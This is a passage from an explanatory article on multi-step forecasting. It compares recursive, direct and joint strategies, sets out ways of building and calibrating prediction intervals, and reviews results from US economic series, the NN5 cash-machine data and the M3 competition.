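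However, the targets are still the real values, so the model can learn the wrong rule. In text generation, the fed-back prediction is a word drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. For the AR(1) with φ = 0.9, this is like feeding back 0.9 times today's value plus a random shock. That shock is unrelated to the one that hit the real series, so the fed-back value predicts the following real value less accurately than the real input would. Regressing the following real value on the fed-back one gives a slope of 0.73 instead of 0.9. Mixing such inputs with real ones pulls the estimate below 0.9 however long the series is. Feeding back the average prediction, without a random shock, leaves the slope at 0.9 in this example.

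Data as Demonstrator, a method from Venkatraman and colleagues, adds the model's own predictions to the training inputs and pairs each one with the real value from the next time step. At the temperature station, the fitted model uses the day 1 reading of +3 to predict +1.5 for day 2. The actual readings were +3 on day 2 and +1 on day 3, so the method adds a training row with input +1.5 and target +1. The forecaster does this along many rollouts, refits the model on the old and new rows together, and repeats the process with the new model. She can then keep whichever version forecasts best on validation data. Unlike whole-rollout training, this needs only ordinary one-step fitting, so it works with models that have no gradients to backpropagate, such as decision trees.

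The added rows are useful only while the predicted path stays close to the real one. In the chaotic example, the slightly misread starting value leads to a forecast of 0.55 after twelve steps, when the real value is 0.15. The next real value is about 0.50, so the method adds a row that pairs 0.55 with 0.50. The true rule turns 0.55 into 0.99, so a perfect model would get worse by learning from this row. Shorter rollouts reduce the problem, but they also provide fewer training examples for the longer horizons, where the forecaster wanted help.

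### One family of strategies

*Stratify* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024; published in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2025) extends rectify into a framework that covers most of these strategies. Each forecast is the sum of a base and a correction. Either part can use RecMO, DIRMO or DirRec in blocks, with any block size that divides the horizon evenly. A 12-step horizon allows six block sizes and 16 distinct strategies, which give 256 possible pairs of base and correction. Rectify is the pair with a one-step recursive base and one-step direct corrections.

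Tests of the framework covered 18 datasets, mostly traffic, energy and weather series, at horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps. Each model took the last 160 values of a single series as input. The five kinds of model were random forests, which average many decision trees, and four kinds of neural network. With three random seeds, this makes 1,080 experiments. In over 84% of them, the best new pair had a lower MSE than the best established strategy.

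| Model | Mean MSE of best new pair ÷ best established strategy | Share of experiments in which the new pair won |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.95 | 70% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.86 | 92% |
| Recurrent network | 0.72 | 97% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory | 0.75 | 91% |
| Transformer | 0.85 | 90% |

These ratios overstate what a forecaster would gain. They compare the best of many new pairs with the best of far fewer established strategies. At horizon 10, the full grid has 100 pairs and only about ten established strategies. If all of them were equally good and their errors differed only by chance, a new pair would come first about nine times in ten. That is close to the 92% for the multilayer perceptron, the only model for which Green and colleagues ran the full grid. A forecaster must also choose a pair before seeing the outcome, and may not choose the best one.

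Some of the largest gains were in forecasts that remained poor. On the electricity data, the recurrent network's ratio was 0.66, but its best new pair still had an MSE of about 1.54 million at 10 steps. Predicting the series' average would give 0.985 million, and the multilayer perceptron reached about 15,000. Random forests, which had the lowest error on 11 of the 18 datasets at that horizon, gained least. The preprint's table of errors for the multilayer perceptron's established strategies repeats the figures for its new pairs, so readers can't recompute that model's gain from the raw errors.

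The rankings across datasets are better evidence that some new pairs are good. For the recurrent network and the LSTM, the four best pairs ranked significantly higher than every established strategy, and all four used a correction that covers the whole horizon at once. For the other models, the best pairs ranked significantly higher than half to three-quarters of the established strategies. No established strategy was significantly better than another. The best pairs were also chosen after the results were known, though a pair must do well on many datasets to rank highly.

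For every model except the multilayer perceptron, Green and colleagues tested only pairs with RecMO in both parts, because training the others would have taken too long. They estimated that the direct and DirRec strategies alone would have required over 86,400 Transformers at horizon 80. Of the pairs they tested, the same one had the best average rank for all four models. Its base predicts half the horizon and runs twice, and its correction covers the whole horizon. For the shopkeeper, this means one model with six outputs and one with 12, and predictions become inputs only once.

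## How does each strategy produce prediction intervals, and are they wide enough?

The strategies give one number for each horizon. A shopkeeper deciding how much stock to hold also needs to know how far sales might stray from that number. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome. If 78 out of a hundred 90% intervals do, coverage is 78%.

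Coverage alone is a poor measure of interval quality, because a forecaster could reach 90% by giving infinitely wide intervals nine times out of ten and empty ones the tenth time. The Winkler score, where lower is better, is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end, so an interval 10 wide that misses by 1 scores 30.

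### Intervals from a recursive model

For a linear model with normally distributed shocks, the forecaster can calculate the interval from a formula. The AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and shock variance 1 has a forecast error variance of 1 at one step, 3.00 at four steps and 4.84 at twelve. A normal variable lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. If today's value is 10, the 90% intervals at these horizons are 9 ± 1.6, 6.6 ± 2.8 and 2.8 ± 3.6.

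Most nonlinear models have no such formula, so the forecaster simulates paths with random shocks, as she would to remove the plug-in bias. With 1,000 paths, she sorts the values at each horizon and drops the lowest 50 and highest 50 to get a 90% interval.

Resampling the shocks from the model's past one-step errors, instead of drawing them from a normal distribution, preserves the shape of the error distribution. If the errors were mostly small and negative with an occasional large positive one, the resampled interval extends further above the forecast than below it. Resampling still relies on the shocks being independent of one another and equally variable over time.

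Each path can also use different coefficients, drawn from the range of values consistent with the data. The spread of the paths then reflects both estimation error and future shocks. The course notes *prediction intervals via MC* work through an example with a model of population growth.

### Why these intervals tend to be too narrow

The statistician Rob Hyndman, in R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models may contain only 71% to 87% of outcomes. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error: future shocks, estimated coefficients, choices such as the number of lags, a wrong model of the past, and a future that no longer follows the model. Standard intervals usually account only for future shocks.

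Suppose the forecaster has 100 observations of the AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and estimates φ as 0.85, a little over one standard deviation too low. Even if she knows the shock variance, the formula gives an error variance of 3.53 at twelve steps, while the true MSE of her forecasts is 4.95. Her 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes at one step and 84% at twelve. Most of the shortfall occurs because her low estimate of φ makes shocks appear to fade too quickly.

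Past errors can also be too small if they come from the data used to fit the model. The shopkeeper's linear model with 12 lags has 13 coefficients and 108 training rows. Its squared errors average about 12% less than the shock variance on those rows and about 12% more on new data. A 90% interval based on the raw training errors would cover roughly 85% of outcomes at the first step. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gives this gap in performance between past and new data as the reason intervals tend to be too narrow.

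Misspecification can make an interval too narrow or too wide. With a recursive AR(1) fitted to a long stationary series, the formula gives an error variance of (1 − ρ₁²ʰ) times the series variance, where ρₕ is the autocorrelation at lag h. For positive ρ₁, this is too small if ρₕ is below ρ₁ʰ and too large if it is above. In Patton and Timmermann's series with coefficients 0.1 and 0.8, the two-step interval from a one-lag model is 21% too wide. Ignoring the second lag makes the forecast less accurate, but the interval allows for even larger errors than the forecast makes. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* (2012) also warns that models can overstate uncertainty by using too little information.

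In practice, though, intervals are more often too narrow. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, think the biggest reason is probably that forecasters calculate intervals as if the model were correct. They also blame the assumption of normal errors, which understates the risk of extreme outcomes.

### Intervals from direct forecasts

A direct model can estimate the ends of an interval without any assumption about how shocks accumulate. In quantile regression, the forecaster trains one model for each end. For the upper end of a 90% interval, the training loss is 0.95 per unit of error when the outcome is above the prediction and 0.05 per unit when it is below. A slightly higher prediction reduces the loss on outcomes above it and increases the loss on those below. The two effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction, as the upper end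 of a 90% interval requires.

The shopkeeper would need 24 models, one for each end of each of the 12 monthly intervals. The two models for month 12 have 97 training rows, and only about five of those rows should lie beyond each end, so the models' estimates are imprecise.

Conformal prediction instead uses past forecast errors to build an interval around any point forecast. For a three-step interval, the forecaster runs a rolling-origin test of three-step forecasts and sorts the absolute errors. With 19 errors, she adds the 18th smallest to the new forecast for the upper end and subtracts it for the lower end. If the 19 errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 20, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 18 smallest. The interval therefore has at least 90% coverage, whatever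 the model or the distribution of the errors. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine past errors.

These intervals include the effects of wrong coefficients, a wrong model and any changes during the calibration period, because all of these affected the real errors. They can't allow for a change unlike any in that period.

Errors in a time series are rarely exchangeable, however, because multi-step errors from nearby origins share shocks. For the AR(1) with φ = 0.9, twelve-step errors from neighbouring origins have a correlation of 0.88. A set of 60 consecutive monthly errors at this horizon contains at most five that share no shocks with one another, and five independent errors are too few for a 90% interval. A calm year can make dozens of the errors small together. Wang and Hyndman (2024) also note, in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, that an h-step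 error becomes known only h periods after the forecast, so the latest 12-month error available today comes from a forecast made a year ago.

Adaptive methods adjust the intervals as outcomes arrive. One version starts with an allowed miss rate of 10%. It lowers that rate by 0.45 percentage points after each miss, which usually widens the next interval, and raises it by 0.05 points after each hit, so nine hits cancel one miss. Wang and Hyndman's method, AcMCP, adjusts the ends of the interval directly and adds a forecast of the next error based on the overlap between errors. They prove that its long-run coverage at each horizon is at least the nominal level however the series changes, under conditions on the size of the errors and on the correction rule. The guarantee does not cover any particular date or stretch of dates. It is also weak in short tests, because the delay before outcomes are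 known allows a shortfall of up to 2h/n after n forecasts at h steps ahead, or 18 percentage points for 131 forecasts at 12 steps.

Many studies also calibrate recursive forecasts on their own h-step errors. *SAGA* (2026) combines quantile estimates with conformal calibration for a multi-step autoregressive model. It calibrates the intervals on the 1980–82 birth cohorts and tests them on the 1983–85 cohorts. Coverage was within half a percentage point of the nominal level at every level tested. Exchangeability is more plausible for these data than for one long series, because they contain many separate people.

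### Totals and peaks need whole paths

A shopkeeper ordering stock for four months needs an interval for total sales, and four accurate monthly intervals don't provide one. In the AR(1) with φ = 0.9 and shock variance 1, the first shock affects all four values and adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439 times its size to the total. The second, third and fourth shocks have weights of 2.71, 1.9 and 1. The variance of the total is the sum of the squared weights:

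3.439² + 2.71² + 1.9² + 1² = 23.78,

so its standard deviation is 4.88. The error variances at the four horizons are 1, 1.81, 2.47 and 3.00. Adding them as if the errors were independent gives 8.27 and a standard deviation of 2.88. That interval is 59% as wide as it should be, and a nominal 90% interval would cover only 67% of totals. Adding the four standard deviations instead gives 5.65, which is 16% too wide, because it treats the errors as perfectly correlated.

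A peak also depends on how the values are related. Suppose sales in each of two months will be either 60 or 100, with equal chances. If exactly one month will reach 100, the peak is always 100 and the total is always 160. If both months will have the same sales, the peak is 60 or 100 and the total is 120 or 200. The monthly distributions are identical in both cases. The highest average forecast is 80, which can't be the peak in either case. Separate distributions also can't show which month is likely to have the peak.

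Simulated recursive paths give all these quantities directly. The forecaster adds up each path, or finds its highest value and the month in which it occurs, and looks at the spread across paths. This works only if the one-step model captures the dependence between steps correctly. For the noisy sensor from the earlier section, the one-lag recursive model gives intervals of about the right width at each individual horizon, but its intervals for a 12-step total are too narrow. The simulated totals have a standard deviation of 7.7, compared with 10.8 for the real errors, so a 90% interval covers only about 76% of totals. The model lets the signal fade too quickly, as it does in its point forecasts.

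Direct forecasts need an extra step to become paths. One method uses a copula, which describes how variables depend on one another separately from their individual distributions. For each past origin, the forecaster finds the percentile of each outcome in its forecast distribution, for example the 80th for one month and the 70th for the next. She estimates how the percentiles for different months are correlated, draws new sets of percentiles with the same correlations, and converts each percentile into a value using that month's distribution. A 12-month path requires estimating 66 pairwise correlations, usually from overlapping data.

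Another method reorders draws to match patterns in past errors. Suppose the forecaster draws 1, 2 and 3 from the distribution for month 1, and 2, 4 and 6 from the one for month 2. She also has the errors from three past pairs of months.

| Past errors, months 1 and 2 | Ranks | New path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0 | lowest, middle | 1, 4 | 5 |
| +2, −1 | highest, lowest | 3, 2 | 5 |
| 0, +3 | middle, highest | 2, 6 | 8 |

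Each month keeps its own three values, so its interval does not change, but the paths now have the dependence found in the past errors. The forecaster needs one past pattern for every path. If she needs only the total, she can more simply train a direct model on past four-month totals and calibrate it on its own errors. She would need another model to forecast a peak.

Intervals meant to cover a whole path must also be wider than intervals for separate months. If each of four monthly intervals has 90% coverage, all four contain their outcomes between 60% and 90% of the time, depending on how the errors are related. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, tests a method that divides a 10% miss rate equally among 12 months, or 0.83% each. This limits the chance of any miss, but by the ranking argument it needs at least 119 past errors for each month.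 Li, Menacho and Rodríguez (2025), in *Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, argue that such strict simultaneous coverage makes intervals too wide, while calibrating each horizon separately ignores the correlation between them. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) builds a single set for the whole path from the combined errors, after rescaling the errors at each horizon so that later ones don't dominate.

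### Measured coverage

*Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* uses the 1,001 series of the first Makridakis forecasting competition. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share on the data used for fitting, but much higher on new data, for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Makridakis and colleagues applied automatic exponential smoothing and ARIMA, a family of linear models that extends the AR(p), to the thousands of series in the first and third competitions. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals fell as low as 76.8% and never exceeded 95%, and ARIMA did particularly badly.

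M4, the 2018 competition with 100,000 series, called for 95% intervals as well as point forecasts. The organisers ranked the intervals by a scaled version of the Winkler score and also reported the gap between coverage and 95% (MOFC, *M4 competition*). Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) report in *The M4 competition* that the two methods with the best point forecasts also estimated uncertainty very precisely, which they believe no earlier method had done. The runner-up, FFORMA, weights and combines the intervals from several simpler methods. When Makridakis and colleagues ran it on the two older datasets, its average coverage was 94.5%.

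*The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) also found that combining intervals helps. On the M4 data, its weighted combinations scored better than each of eight individual methods at every nominal level from 80% to 99%. But the M4 score averages over horizons, so a method can score well even if its intervals are too wide at short horizons and too narrow at long ones.

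Wang and Hyndman report coverage at each horizon. In one test, they forecast monthly spending on eating out in the Australian state of Victoria up to 12 months ahead by averaging three standard models. They calibrated the intervals on five years of errors, with a nominal coverage of 90%.

| Horizon (months) | Coverage, adaptive method | Coverage, AcMCP | Median width, adaptive method | Median width, AcMCP |
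|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 65 | 63 |
| 6 | 91.6% | 90.9% | 126 | 179 |
| 9 | 86.1% | 89.8% | 162 | 169 |
| 12 | 85.5% | 91.6% | 182 | 297 |

The adaptive method's coverage fell at long horizons, even though tuning its step size on the test data gave it an advantage. AcMCP kept its coverage near 90%, but at 12 months its median interval was over 60% wider. The difference in coverage at that horizon is eight forecasts out of 131, and those forecasts overlap, so it is weak evidence that AcMCP is better. Plain conformal intervals also had too little coverage from eight months onwards, as expected with only 60 overlapping errors for calibration.

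Coverage stayed close to its target when the calibration data were long relative to the horizon. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, calibrated the Australian market operator's electricity price forecasts for 15 to 60 minutes ahead, using the latest 192 errors at each horizon. For New South Wales, plain conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 90.5% to 90.7% of prices at all four horizons, over about 2,400 forecasts each. Their mean width rose from 38 to 68 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour as the horizon lengthened. AcMCP's intervals were 9% to 12% narrower and covered about 89%, but the plain method had the better Winkler score at the two longer horizons. Coverage over stretches of 100 forecasts still varied appreciably.

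Formula-based intervals can be wide enough. Sabashvili forecast more than 3,000 monthly sales series 12 months ahead with ARIMA, and the formula's intervals reached their 90% coverage target. Plain conformal intervals calibrated separately for each horizon also reached it and had the best Winkler scores, while three other conformal methods fell short. Coverage in this benchmark is averaged over the 12 months, so it could still be below target at the longest horizons. In Wang and Hyndman's test on daily electricity demand in Victoria, the formula's intervals were consistently too wide, with coverage above the target.

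## What have economic comparisons and forecasting competitions shown?

Theory can't settle the choice between recursive and direct forecasts, because the answer depends on how wrong the one-step model is. The clearest evidence comes from studies that run both strategies with the same learner on the same series and dates, so that only the strategy differs. The large economic comparisons and the NN5 study of cash withdrawals have this design. Competition rankings compare whole systems, which also differ in their models, data preparation and the number of forecasts they average.

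### 170 US economic series

Marcellino and colleagues collected 170 monthly US series covering 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, construction, inventories, interest rates, share prices, consumer prices, wages and money. For most series, the rolling-origin test starts in January 1979 and moves forward a month at a time, with an expanding window. The horizons are 3, 6, 12 and 24 months.

Many of these series drift upwards, so the models use monthly growth rates. To forecast employment 24 months ahead, the recursive forecaster predicts growth in each of the next 24 months and adds up the predictions. The direct forecaster regresses growth over a 24-month period on the monthly growth rates just before it.

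Each strategy used four rules for the number of lags. Two rules fixed it at 4 or 12, and the other two chose the number up to 12 that minimized the AIC or BIC criterion. BIC penalizes extra lags more heavily than AIC and tends to choose fewer of them. The table gives the direct MSE divided by the recursive MSE, averaged over the 170 series. Values above 1 favour recursion.

| Lag rule | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
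|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| BIC | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| AIC | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

Recursive and direct forecasts are about equally accurate up to a year ahead, but recursive forecasts are more accurate at two years under every lag rule. Estimation variance is the likely reason. The first 24-month forecasts were based on about 19 years of data, which contain only nine separate two-year periods. Direct forecasts also did slightly better relative to recursive ones in the second half of the test period, when the models had more data.

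The results varied widely across series, which the averages don't show. With four lags and a 24-month horizon, the direct MSE was at least 15% lower than the recursive MSE for a tenth of the series and at least 23% higher for another tenth.

To judge whether differences of 1% or 2% were meaningful, Marcellino and colleagues simulated 200 datasets in which the recursive model was correct, so direct forecasts should lose. With four lags, the real ratios at 3, 6 and 12 months were lower than in any simulated dataset. Even the tie at 12 months is therefore evidence that four lags are too few for some series. With 12 lags, the real ratios were higher than in any simulated dataset, so direct forecasts lost by more than estimation error alone would explain. The simulated series had constant coefficients, which real series may not have.

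Among the eight combinations of strategy and lag rule, a recursive method had the lowest MSE for about 70% of the series at 3 months and 81% at 24 months. Recursion with AIC was the best overall, and no other method had a lower average MSE at any horizon.

Marcellino and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of series, using the past of both to forecast each. This roughly doubles the number of coefficients, and direct forecasts did even worse relative to recursive ones. At 24 months, the average ratio of direct to recursive error was 1.09 with four lags and 1.16 with twelve.

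### Why prices are different

The 35 series on prices, wages and money behave differently from the rest. Their average ratio at 12 months was 0.87 with four lags, which clearly favors direct forecasts, and 1.00 with 12 lags, which favors neither method. Here are the 12-month MSEs of four methods, each divided by the MSE of a recursive model with four lags.

| Method | Prices, wages and money | All other series |
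|---|---|---|
| Recursive, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recursive, 12 lags | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| Direct, 4 lags | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Direct, 12 lags | 0.79 | 1.06 |

For prices, switching from a recursive to a direct model with four lags cut the MSE by 13%, while giving the recursive model 12 lags instead cut it by 20%. With 12 lags, the choice of strategy barely mattered. For the other series, both the extra lags and the direct strategy made forecasts slightly worse.

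Marcellino and colleagues explain the difference by a large moving-average component, which means that the series partly reverses its latest shock. In the simplest version, the change in inflation from one month to the next is

εₜ − θεₜ₋₁.

If θ is 0.9, next month's inflation undoes 90% of this month's surprise and the other 10% lasts. Marcellino and colleagues fitted slightly richer models of this kind to the eight wage and price series on which direct forecasts improved most on recursive ones. The estimates of θ ranged from 0.50 to 0.94, and seven of the eight were at least 0.69.

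Such a series is a slow trend with a lot of monthly noise on top, like the noisy sensor's readings, which have a θ of about 0.72. A forecaster has to average over many months to see the trend. With θ = 0.9, the ideal weight on each past month is 10% smaller than on the month after it, so the latest four months carry only 34% of the total weight and the latest twelve carry 72%.

A worked example shows what this does to a recursive forecast. Suppose the trend accounts for a fifth of the variance of monthly inflation and hardly moves within two years, so that any two months in that span have a correlation of about 0.2. The best four-lag model then puts a weight of 0.125 on each of the past four months. Suppose also that inflation was 0.1 percentage points above its long-run average in each of the past 12 months. Because the trend hardly moves, the direct model has the same weights at every horizon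 and predicts 0.05 points above average for each month of the coming year, or 0.6 in total. The recursive model also predicts 0.05 for the first month, but it then uses its own forecasts as inputs in place of observed inflation. Because these forecasts are closer to the average than the observed months were, each new forecast is smaller than the last. By the twelfth month the forecast is 0.003, and the total for the year is 0.24.

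With 12 lags, each weight is 0.0625. The direct forecast for the year is 0.90 points above average, and the recursive forecast is 0.77 points above. The recursive model still returns to the average too quickly, but most of its inputs are real readings for the first half of the year, and its error is much smaller.

Economists disagree about whether to model inflation itself or changes in inflation, but Marcellino and colleagues found the same general pattern with both.

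### Small samples and more variables

Recursion should have its largest advantage when data are scarce. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2009), in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, calculated the errors of recursive and direct forecasts for a correctly specified AR(1) with φ = 0.9, using samples of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 observations and horizons up to 12. Recursion's advantage was largest with short samples and long horizons, and it shrank quickly as the sample grew. The advantage depends on the horizon as a fraction of the sample. That fraction is about 0.1 for the first 24-month forecasts in the economic comparison, the same as for a five-step forecast from 50 observations.

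They also proved that, for an AR(1) with symmetric shocks, the errors of both strategies average zero in samples of any size, even though the estimated coefficients are biased in small samples. This average is over all possible starting points. From any particular starting value away from the mean, both forecasts are usually biased.

On the same 170 economic series, Pesaran and colleagues confirmed that recursion was best overall among methods that use only a series' own past. They then added information from the other series, condensing each of the five categories into a single factor to keep the number of coefficients small. Each factor is a weighted average that captures as much of its category's common movement as possible. Adding these factors generally improved forecasts, except for prices and wages.

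The version published in 2011, *Variable selection, estimation and inference for multi-period forecasting problems*, makes two changes to how direct models are fitted that can make their forecasts more accurate. Standard AIC treats a model's errors as independent, but the errors of a 12-month regression overlap, so AIC can choose the wrong number of lags. Pesaran and colleagues adjusted AIC for the overlap and used an estimation method that allows for the correlation between errors. Some of the direct strategy's disadvantage in the earlier comparison may therefore come from the conventional fitting method, which most forecasters still use.

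### Later years and assumed paths

Central banks often want forecasts based on an assumption, such as inflation over the next year if the interest rate follows a given path. Banks make similar forecasts for stress tests. Economists call these conditional forecasts and nearly always produce them recursively. They fit a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each series from recent values of all the series, and iterate it. They then adjust the inflation forecast according to how far the assumed interest rates differ from the model's predictions.

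McCracken and McGillicuddy compared this approach with a direct regression in *An empirical investigation of direct and iterated multistep conditional forecasts* (2019). The direct model regresses the change in prices over the whole horizon on the recent past of both series and on the interest rate in each month of the horizon. They used the interest rates that actually followed as the assumed path, because forecasts based on any other path would have no outcome to be compared with. Both strategies therefore receive some information about the future that a real forecaster would lack.

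McCracken and McGillicuddy followed the design of Marcellino and colleagues, drawing 2,000 pairs from 121 monthly US series. Over the same years as the earlier study, their results were similar. Recursion was usually a little better, but direct forecasts had some advantage for prices, wages and money. The results differed over later years. The table, from slides they presented in 2017, gives the average ratio of direct to recursive MSE at 12 months.

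| Data begin | Forecasts tested on | Prices, wages, money: 4 lags | Prices, wages, money: 12 lags | Pairs without these: 4 lags | Pairs without these: 12 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1979–2002 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1959 | 2003–2016 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 1984 | 2003–2016 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

In the older test period, using 12 lags removed the advantage of direct forecasts for prices, as Marcellino and colleagues had found. In the newer period, with data from 1984 onwards, direct forecasts of prices, wages and money had an MSE about 17% lower than recursive forecasts, however many lags the models had. For the other series, the two strategies performed about equally well.

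The assumed paths do not explain the change, because it also appears in McCracken and McGillicuddy's ordinary forecasts. They made these for 150 groups of three series, each with one real, one financial and one nominal variable, such as consumer prices or hourly earnings. For the nominal variables at 24 months with 12 lags, the average ratio was 0.98 in the older period and 0.52 with data from 1984 onwards. That is a very large gain for direct forecasts, but the evidence is limited because the 150 groups contain only five different nominal series, each used 30 times, and the test period covers only about six separate two-year periods.

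It is unclear why direct forecasts improved. Marcellino and colleagues had suggested that they gain from longer samples, but here they gained when the sample was shortened. McCracken and McGillicuddy tested the obvious explanation, misspecification, but found less evidence of it in the data from 1984 onwards, the opposite of what would explain the improvement. They found some evidence that the fit of the direct models had held up better than that of the vector autoregressions, and suggest that simpler models may perform better in a period when most variables were hard to predict.

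Łapiński and Ziółkowski (2025), in *Ensembled Direct Multi Step forecasting methodology*, report that their method improved forecasts of GDP, consumer prices, employment and share indices by 33% on average, compared with a recursive version of the same combination of models. Their "direct" method adds earlier predictions to the training data and refits the model before forecasting further ahead, so no model learns to predict a distant value from observed inputs. For a linear autoregression fitted by least squares, refitting on its own predictions changes nothing, because the added points lie exactly on the fitted line. The 33% improvement is therefore not evidence for using a separate model at each horizon.

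### Cash machines

NN5 was a forecasting competition with 111 daily series, each covering about two years of withdrawals from a cash machine in the UK. Entrants had to forecast the next 56 days. The series have strong weekly patterns, gaps and unusual values. Ben Taieb and colleagues used them to compare forecasting strategies, using the same nearest-neighbour model for each.

The competition's error measure was the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. For each day it divides the size of the error by the average of the forecast and the outcome:

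sMAPE = 100 × the average of |forecast − outcome| / ((forecast + outcome)/2).

If the forecast is 12 and the outcome is 8, the error is 4 divided by their average of 10, or 40%. Because the error is a percentage, busy and quiet machines count equally. The measure isn't quite symmetric, despite its name. If the outcome is 10, a forecast of 15 scores 40% and a forecast of 5 scores 67%. If the outcome is zero, any nonzero forecast scores 200%.

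Ben Taieb and colleagues tried 12 configurations, with and without removing seasonal patterns, with and without searching for the most useful lags, and with three ways of setting the number of neighbours. The three ways were to use the single number that did best on the neighbours themselves, to average the forecasts from many numbers with equal weights, or to average them with unequal weights. These are the errors on the competition's 56 days with seasonal patterns removed and lags selected.

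| Strategy | One chosen number of neighbours | Equal-weight average over many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 23.91 | 21.54 |
| DirRec | 23.66 | 21.48 |
| Recursive | 22.57 | 21.39 |
| Joint, neighbours chosen by forecast error | 20.74 | 20.28 |
| Joint, neighbours chosen by autocorrelation | 20.39 | 20.28 |

The joint strategy had a lower error than both the recursive and the direct strategy in all 12 configurations. Recursion beat direct forecasting in nine of the 12, sometimes by very little. The two were nearly tied in the averaged column, although recursion ranked significantly higher across the 111 series.

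Averaging over numbers of neighbours lowered the direct error by 2.4 points, the recursive error by 1.2 and the joint errors by less than 0.5. This suggests that much of the direct strategy's loss came from variance. It makes 56 separate choices of how many neighbours to use, each from noisy data, while the joint strategy makes one choice using all 56 days. A joint nearest-neighbour forecast is also an average of real 56-day stretches, so it keeps patterns that separate forecasts might break up.

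DirRec, which trains a new model for each day and adds the earlier predictions to its inputs, did badly when the seasonal patterns were left in. Its error was 44.97 without lag selection, compared with 24.48 for direct forecasts and 24.22 for recursive ones. This is probably because its models have too many inputs. The series had 24 lags on average, so the model for day 56 compares past windows on about 79 values, 55 of them predictions. With fewer than 700 days of data, few windows match closely. DirRec had done best in Sorjamaa and Lendasse's test on two series, but that result did not carry over to this wider comparison.

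The comparison covers one type of learner and one type of data. But other researchers had forecast the same machines with Gaussian processes, a different kind of flexible model, and Ben Taieb and colleagues quote their errors on an earlier test period. The iterated version had an error of 19.90 and the direct version 21.22, so the two methods ranked in the same order.

The joint method scored 20.28, which would have beaten the competition's best machine-learning entry (20.4) and the next two (20.5 and 20.6). Ben Taieb and colleagues chose its configuration on earlier data before applying it to the competition's 56 days. Scores therefore differed much more between strategies using the same learner than between the leading teams.

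### Monthly series from M3

The M3 competition, whose results came out in 2000, had 3,003 business and economic series. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) tested three strategies with small neural networks on 1,045 of the monthly series, holding back the last 18 months of each. The paper uses "direct" for the joint strategy, in which one network has 18 outputs, and "multi-neural network" for the direct strategy, which has one network for each of the 18 months.

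They used an ordinary network with a single hidden layer and a Bayesian version, which starts from assumptions about how large its parameters are likely to be. The software for the Bayesian network couldn't produce joint forecasts. The errors are sMAPEs, and computing time is given as a multiple of the time taken by a simple forecast that repeats the latest seasonally adjusted value.

| Method | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | All months | Computing time |
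|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, recursive | 9.53 | 12.34 | 15.00 | 12.29 | 246 |
| Ordinary network, direct | 9.53 | 12.69 | 16.08 | 12.77 | 4,007 |
| Ordinary network, joint | 10.72 | 13.55 | 16.20 | 13.49 | 439 |
| Bayesian network, recursive | 9.39 | 12.08 | 14.80 | 12.09 | 142 |
| Bayesian network, direct | 9.48 | 12.70 | 15.96 | 12.71 | 2,046 |
| Theta, a simple statistical method | 8.96 | 10.53 | 13.19 | 10.89 | 1.7 |

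Recursive and direct forecasts were equally accurate for the first six months, after which the recursive forecasts were more accurate. This matches the economic studies, where direct forecasts did worse at long horizons. The direct network scored 12.77, the same as repeating the latest seasonally adjusted value, and took about 16 times as long to compute as the recursive network.

The joint strategy came last on the M3 series and first on the cash machines. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. After removing the test months, the M3 series have between 63 and 108 values. The largest network in the study has five lags and 11 hidden units, which makes 78 parameters with one output and 282 with 18. The joint network has to learn those 282 parameters from 41 to 86 training rows. Each cash machine had over 600 daily readings, and a nearest-neighbour model needs no extra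 parameters to predict 56 days instead of one.

The design also tended to favour the recursive strategy, which needs a network suited to one-step forecasting. Makridakis and colleagues chose the data preparation that gave the best one-step forecasts, and took the two networks that did best one step ahead into the longer test. Other choices might have suited the direct or joint networks better. The test also has only one forecast origin per series.

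None of the networks beat the statistical methods on average sMAPE. Theta, which combines a trend line with exponential smoothing, had the lowest error, and ARIMA, which iterates a linear one-step model, scored 11.28. The gap between the best recursive network and Theta was larger than the gap between recursive and direct networks, so with a hundred monthly values, the choice of model mattered more than the choice between recursive and direct forecasting.

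### The leading entries in M4 and M5

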